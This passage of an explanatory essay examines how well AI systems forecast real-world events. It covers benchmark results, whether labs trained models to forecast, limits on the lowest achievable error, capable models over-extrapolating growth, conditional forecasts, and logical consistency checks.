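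Even if pretraining caused most of the improvement, this would be evidence against the strong version of the claim, because models would have become better forecasters without practising on forecasting questions. But the improvement would then tell us much less about whether training on mathematics and code helps with judgment. A defender of the claim could correctly point out that developers can check next-word predictions immediately. The defender would then have to accept that immediate feedback on one task can improve performance on another whose answers take months to arrive.

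### Fresher knowledge and better searching

A newer model may forecast better only because it knows more recent facts. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites the Daily Oracle benchmark, where models' performance fell over four years as their training data aged, by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions. Giving the models recent articles reduced the decline but did not remove it.

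Metaculus deals with this by counting only the forecasts a model makes within a year of its first one. A model's knowledge can still be up to a year older than another's on the same question, but if the Daily Oracle figures are a fair guide, this should lower its accuracy by only a few percent. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it still came fourth among the 65 bots in spring 2026, ahead of several models released months later. Newer knowledge probably explains more of the trend for ForecastBench models that aren't given news, since nearly everything they know about current events comes from training.

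Better searching can't explain much of the difference between Metaculus's bots, because the usual setup runs one search before the model starts. Metaculus tried eleven research setups with DeepSeek-R1. The best, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, averaged 3.47 points, compared with 3.23 for AskNews, and three others did clearly worse than AskNews. Metaculus concludes that no search provider is reliably better than the rest, which may be too strong given those three. But none of the setups brought R1 near the 11.32 points that GPT-5.1 scored with AskNews.

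### Whether the laboratories trained for it

The main concern is that developers may have been training general models to forecast without saying so. Mantic wrote in its March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines that the leading forecasting systems used off-the-shelf models that, to its knowledge, nobody had explicitly trained to forecast. It credited the improvement in tournaments mainly to these models and said that better forecasting systems had accelerated it. Mantic placed fourth in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup without any fine-tuning. But Mantic does not make these models, so it may not know whether their developers trained them to forecast.

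Some laboratories now have a reason to train models to forecast. xAI and Google DeepMind enter their own systems on ForecastBench, where the main leaderboard permits fine-tuning. When the Forecasting Research Institute described xAI's first entry, it mentioned ordinary search and coding tools but not training. In July 2026, Torchcast held the top three places on the preliminary leaderboard. It told the Institute that it combines commercial models with some it trained itself. Results from the newest systems are therefore becoming harder to treat as evidence that general improvements carry over to forecasting. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 is less likely to reflect such training, since it came before ForecastBench invited outside entries in October 2025.

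The success of cheap direct training on forecasting is another reason to doubt that general models had already received much of it. Mantic's training added 7.2 points to the score of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. If OpenAI had trained that model thoroughly on forecasting outcomes, Mantic should have had less room to improve it. The same argument applies to the open Qwen and DeepSeek models that others have improved this way, but not to the closed models, which outsiders have not trained.

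Mantic's best combination of five forecasts gives a weaker hint that OpenAI and Google did not train their models on outcomes as Mantic did. The combination used two forecasts from Mantic's trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, while the trained model was about as accurate but differed more from both. If all three had been trained on outcomes, their forecasts might have been more alike. Grok 4's forecasts also differed from the others, though models can differ for many reasons unrelated to forecasting training.

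### How general progress compares with direct training

According to the developer who trained DeepSeek V3.1 on a simulated internet of the past, the improvement in forecasting from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, two leading models about two years apart, was smaller than what a few thousand dollars of direct training on forecasting can achieve. The laboratories spent far more than that on general progress over the same period.

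Mantic's result suggests that training a model to forecast is equivalent to about six months of general improvement, rather than two years. On Mantic's scale, 100 points separate a 50% forecast from a perfect one, so each point equals ln 2, or about 0.69, of a Peer point. A gain of 7.2 points is therefore about 5 Peer points, which general models would take five or six months to make at Metaculus's rate of 0.9 a month. The conversion is rough because Mantic tested only yes-or-no questions and Metaculus's trend includes other types, but only a very large error would raise the estimate to two years.

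The two results differ but could both be right. Unlike Mantic's model, the developer's model searched for its own evidence during training. The developer's backtest also used only 100 questions.

The few thousand dollars paid for improving an existing model, DeepSeek V3.1, and did not include the cost of making it. The same developer found that more capable models also became better forecasters after training, so some of the apparent gain from direct training depends on general progress.

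The developer still has a good point that other training has carried over to forecasting only partly. A small amount of direct practice helped a lot, which should not have happened if practice on mathematics and code had already taught models most of what there is to learn about forecasting. Predicting research results shows a similar pattern. On the independent test set in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 67.5% after direct training, while GPT-4.1, a general model with access to retrieved papers, scored 51.4%. These gaps fit the weak version of the claim, which is that models improve more slowly where developers do not reward them.

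### From forecasting to other subjects

Training a model to forecast can also improve its calibration on other tasks. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster on questions from the news and tested it on three benchmarks that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), and GPQA (graduate-level science). Its calibration improved on all three. Its long-range predictions, for events between 2025 and 2028, also contradicted one another less often.

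Better calibration outside forecasting is encouraging because the reward covered only forecasts. A developer could use it to make a model hold back when it is likely to be wrong, which would reduce invented answers. But the model may have carried over only a habit of stating lower confidence. Language models are often overconfident, so this habit alone would improve calibration on almost any subject without improving the model's understanding of it.

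General models may need less calibration training than they used to. Cassi told the Forecasting Research Institute that it does not adjust its forecasts for calibration because current models are already broadly well calibrated. If so, the models plausibly learned calibration in pretraining, which applies a proper scoring rule to their prediction of every word, since the usual reward for right or wrong answers does not teach it.

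## What accuracy on these questions cannot show

By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as elite human forecasters on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts forecasting with chess, where computers are far better than people. They think much of the error in geopolitical forecasts is "irreducible" because it comes from chance, and that people are already close to the minimum possible error.

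### How low a score can go

Even a perfect forecaster, who gives 90% to events with a 90% chance of happening, averages a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on them. More skill cannot lower that average without more information about the events.

The superforecasters score about 0.097 on ForecastBench. The meaning of parity depends heavily on the floor for those questions, which nobody knows. The table shows how a system would score if its probabilities were typically half as far from the truth as the superforecasters'.

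| Assumed floor | Superforecasters' typical error | Score of a system with half that error | Its Brier Index (superforecasters: 68.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 8 percentage points | 0.092 | 69.7 |
| 0.07 | 16 points | 0.077 | 72.3 |
| 0.05 | 22 points | 0.062 | 75.2 |

With a floor of 0.09, halving the error raises the Index by less than one point, a difference that could easily go undetected on ForecastBench. Two forecasters with equal scores could therefore differ greatly in skill, and either could be the better one.

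The lowest error a forecaster can reach also depends on what information is available to them. In September 2024, for example, China's youth unemployment rate for August was uncertain only to people who had not seen the unpublished data. If a system can read more than people can, its lowest possible error may be below theirs, so human performance is an uncertain guide to how accurate forecasts can be.

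Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had never found a decisive refutation of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. He still puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters, for reasons he gives in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He was answering Daniel Reeves, who had co-written a study of bets on American sports and film takings. In that study, prediction markets' errors were only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. Reeves concludes that most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather.

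Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches uncertain. On the Brier score, markets beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 in the sports data, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. This shows that geopolitics is more predictable than sport, but not how much AI could still improve forecasts.

He estimates the highest possible score using three rough analogies with past advances in forecasting and chess. The estimates are 56, 65 and 85 on a Metaculus scale where professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score about 100. If strong forecasters have set a market's probability at 50% and the event is going to happen, he calculates that the best possible AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%. He says these figures are guesses, but they show that a system could be far better than people and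 still give uncertain forecasts on most questions.

There is some evidence that good forecasts had not yet reached the lowest achievable error in 2025, because combining the forecasts from *AIA Forecaster* with prices from busy markets was more accurate than using the prices alone. De Neufville also says that forecasting agents still cannot read some web pages that people can, a fault that developers should be able to fix. Neither point shows that the remaining gains are large.

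If AI systems' scores stay level with those of the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right. If the scores keep improving at their recent rate, Alexander will. In July 2026, Alexander expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. A small AI lead could still be disputed, because Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration.

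Reeves expects a small lead but doesn't think it would show much about AI in general. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares a plateau in forecasting to AI's failure to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. Alexander thinks a plateau would make human-level limits more plausible in research and persuasion too. Reeves has the stronger argument here, because a limit that chance places on predicting elections is no reason to expect a limit in mathematics.

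### Long horizons and rare events

Most scored forecasts looked only weeks or months ahead. Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far tend to have short horizons and plentiful data, while the longer-range ones are still pending.

Forecasters can score well on short-range questions despite errors that matter a great deal over several years. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of falling in any given month, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 1%. Their average Brier scores on monthly questions differ by only 0.0001, too small a gap for a tournament to detect. Over five years, the first forecaster's monthly rate implies a 70% chance that the government falls, and the second's implies 45%.

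Long-range forecasts take years to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports results for the 38 near-term questions that could be scored by mid-2025. The superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them, which is little help in deciding whom to believe about the long-term risks.

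Unprecedented events are also hard to forecast, because forecasters have no obvious set of similar events to count. Progress in AI is the best-documented case. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that in November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with Claude.

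One such miss proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. The exact wording would also matter, since a person and an AI worked on the proof together. A run of misses in the same direction is more worrying, though Alexander says some experts doubt there is a problem.

### When more capable models do worse

Yes-or-no questions can also hide large errors in a model's estimate of how large an outcome could be. Suppose two models each give a 30% chance that an epidemic will exceed 2,000 weekly cases, and it peaks at 500. Both get a Brier score of 0.09. But one also gave a 10% chance of more than 4,000 weekly cases and the other a 10% chance of more than 400,000, a difference that would matter to a hospital planning its beds.

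In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Nick Merrill, Jaeho Lee and Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such errors in 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. They showed each model the start of a series of numbers and asked for five percentiles of the possible outcomes, from the 10th to the 90th. They scored the whole range with a measure that in effect adds up the Brier score at every possible threshold. Then they compared each model's accuracy with its general capability, based on an index of other benchmarks.

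A positive correlation in this table means that more capable models forecast better.

| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics, which grow exponentially and then decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with the same kind of sudden drop | +0.61 |
| Freeciv, a strategy game, at the longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
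| House prices in 19 US cities, three years after December 2005 | −0.67 |
| Twelve episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles before vaccination, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 (not significant) |

The pattern appeared when a quantity grew faster than linearly and might then reverse. More capable models recognised the growth better and extended it further, so their 90th percentiles ended up much too high. Extending the growth was an advantage at short range. Two weeks ahead, the correlation for measles was +0.64.

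In forecasting Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but followed the trend anyway. Its middle forecasts were roughly seven million times too high. This is a failure of judgment in the ordinary sense, because the model had the relevant knowledge and did not use it.

Yes-or-no scoring would have hidden this. More capable models did better on yes-or-no Freeciv questions, with a correlation of +0.45. Converting the same models' ranges into yes-or-no forecasts gave a similar result, so the difference came from the scoring.

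The study's title, in which capable models do worse "when it matters most", is broader than its evidence. The researchers chose the Covid, housing and inflation data because a reversal had already happened, so those results cannot show how often models would fail this way in use. The measles data are stronger evidence because they cover 35 seasons that were not selected for severity. In the real-world tests, models were also given only numbers, without context, and their reasoning was set to a minimum. Telling them that the figures were Covid cases from a particular country turned the correlation between capability and accuracy positive, although similar information made no difference for hyperinflation. More reasoning may not fix the problem either, because the Freeciv result was worse among models that reasoned.

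### Forecasts about one's own choices

People who make decisions usually want to know what will happen if they act. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions in about 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

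Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a health ministry is considering a mask mandate. Three winters in ten are severe, and the ministry orders masks in 80% of severe winters but only 10% of mild ones.

| Chance of exceeding a given number of flu deaths | With a mandate | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| In a severe winter | 50% | 60% |
| In a mild winter | 5% | 10% |
| Conditional forecast | 40% | 14% |
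| With the mix of winters held constant | 18.5% | 25% |

The mandate saves lives in both kinds of winter. But the conditional forecasts make masks appear to nearly triple the danger, because a mandate is more likely in a severe winter. A tournament could score those forecasts by cancelling the question whose condition was not met, but it could never score the last row, because nobody can observe the same winter with and without a mandate.

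The experts suggested forecasting each combination of relevant conditions separately, as in the first two rows, and then combining the results. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team, but an AI system could forecast them all for more money. The method still depends on somebody thinking of the right conditions. At least one company does something like this, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

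The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts with the game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay the game many times to measure the decision's true effect. Real countries are harder to forecast than games, but the experiment could at least show whether a model confuses the effect of a decision with the circumstances that led to it.

### Opponents and unasked questions

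Unlike a virus under a mask mandate, an enemy may change its plans because of a forecast. If a system gives an 80% chance that an attack will come from the north, the defender will move troops there. An attacker who learns of this, or runs the same system, then has a reason to attack from the south. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that a consensus among competing forecasters within a government would make surprise more likely. A record built on elections and unemployment figures does not test how well a system forecasts an enemy who can react, because few of the people who determined those outcomes were trying to defeat the forecaster.

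Tournaments also supply the questions, so they don't test whether a forecaster can think of the right ones. Good Judgment lists this skill among the things ForecastBench leaves out. Before 2020, somebody had to think of asking about a coronavirus pandemic before anyone could estimate its probability. Alexander expects better forecasters to be better at spotting such risks too, which is plausible but untested. The skill resembles research taste, in which AI agents were still far behind people in 2026.

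*Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us* notes that forecasters ask whether something will happen, while a strategist has to decide what to do, often about a secret and complicated problem that would never appear on a public website. De Neufville similarly complains that a single probability is not enough, because a decision maker also needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. He thinks AI could help because it can answer many follow-up questions cheaply.

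### Checking forecasts against one another

Researchers can test forecasts about the distant future for contradictions without waiting for the outcome. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not must add up to 100%. If a forecaster gives 60% to each, a bettor can sell it a $1 contract on each outcome for 60 cents apiece, collect $1.20 and pay out only $1.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. If p is the probability given to an event and q the probability given to its opposite, the measure is −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)). It is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.01, while 89% and 1% score 0.057, although both pairs are ten points off. The second pair is worse because giving the opposite 1% implies giving the event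 99%, and 89% and 99% are far apart in betting odds.

They tested ten rules, including these:

| Check | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no greater than P(B) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, broke the negation rule on 58% of pairs based on questions from forecasting websites, by at least as much as a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%. Across the models tested, those with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores. For the conditional check, the correlation between contradictions and Brier scores was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so that check is an unreliable sign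 of accuracy.

Some consistency checks are more useful than others. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation check without knowing anything, because its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100%. It fails the conditional check, because its probability that two events both happen should be 50% of 50%, or 25%, and it still answers 50%. But even a forecaster that passed every check could be wrong about the world, since false beliefs can be coherent.

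Paleka and colleagues also built a set of 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. When they corrected a model's forecasts to satisfy a particular rule, the corrected forecasts broke that rule less often, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. So some of the correlation between consistency and accuracy may exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

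Newer systems still contradict themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 forecast groups of related questions with the help of a news search. They then trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind each group of forecasts and revise them together. Violations of logical consistency fell by 82% to 90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. A language model not trained for this task removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. Without the reasoning, the trained model improved the score by only 2.7%. The gain in accuracy seems to come largely from reconsidering the evidence, and the training also rewarded accuracy on resolved questions.

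Forecasting practice does not reliably remove contradictions. *OpenForecaster* reports that training on past news reduced consistency violations on questions about 2025 to 2028 by 15% overall, but increased violations of the negation rule by 46%.

### A treaty with a 1% chance

In July 2026 Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. These forecasts were unwelcome because his movement had put its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside the range of questions that AI forecasters answer well, and noted that AI experts had sometimes beaten superforecasters on the future of AI. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject AI forecasts the first time they contradicted his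 views.

Nobody can show that his convenient excuse is wrong. Suppose the true chance of a treaty by some deadline is 20%. There will probably be no treaty, and the 1% forecast will then get a Brier penalty of 0.0001, compared with 0.04 for the correct forecast. The absence of a treaty would favour 1% over 20% by only 0.99 to 0.80, or about 1.24 to 1. Distinguishing 1% from 2.2% would take several hundred similar events.

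The two systems' agreement adds some support, but less than it seems to. Such systems usually run on the same few leading models and read much of the same news, so they can make the same mistake. Consistency checks could catch some errors, such as a system giving this treaty a higher chance than a treaty with any form of verification. But if forecasts of 1% and 20% were each consistent with a system's other forecasts, these checks could not show which was more accurate.

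Shorter-range questions would provide better evidence because forecasters could learn the answers within a year or two. They could estimate whether the two governments will open talks by a certain date, or whether engineers will demonstrate the cryptographic checks. Alexander's movement also needs to know how much its campaign would raise the chance of a treaty, and neither 1% nor 2.2% measures that.
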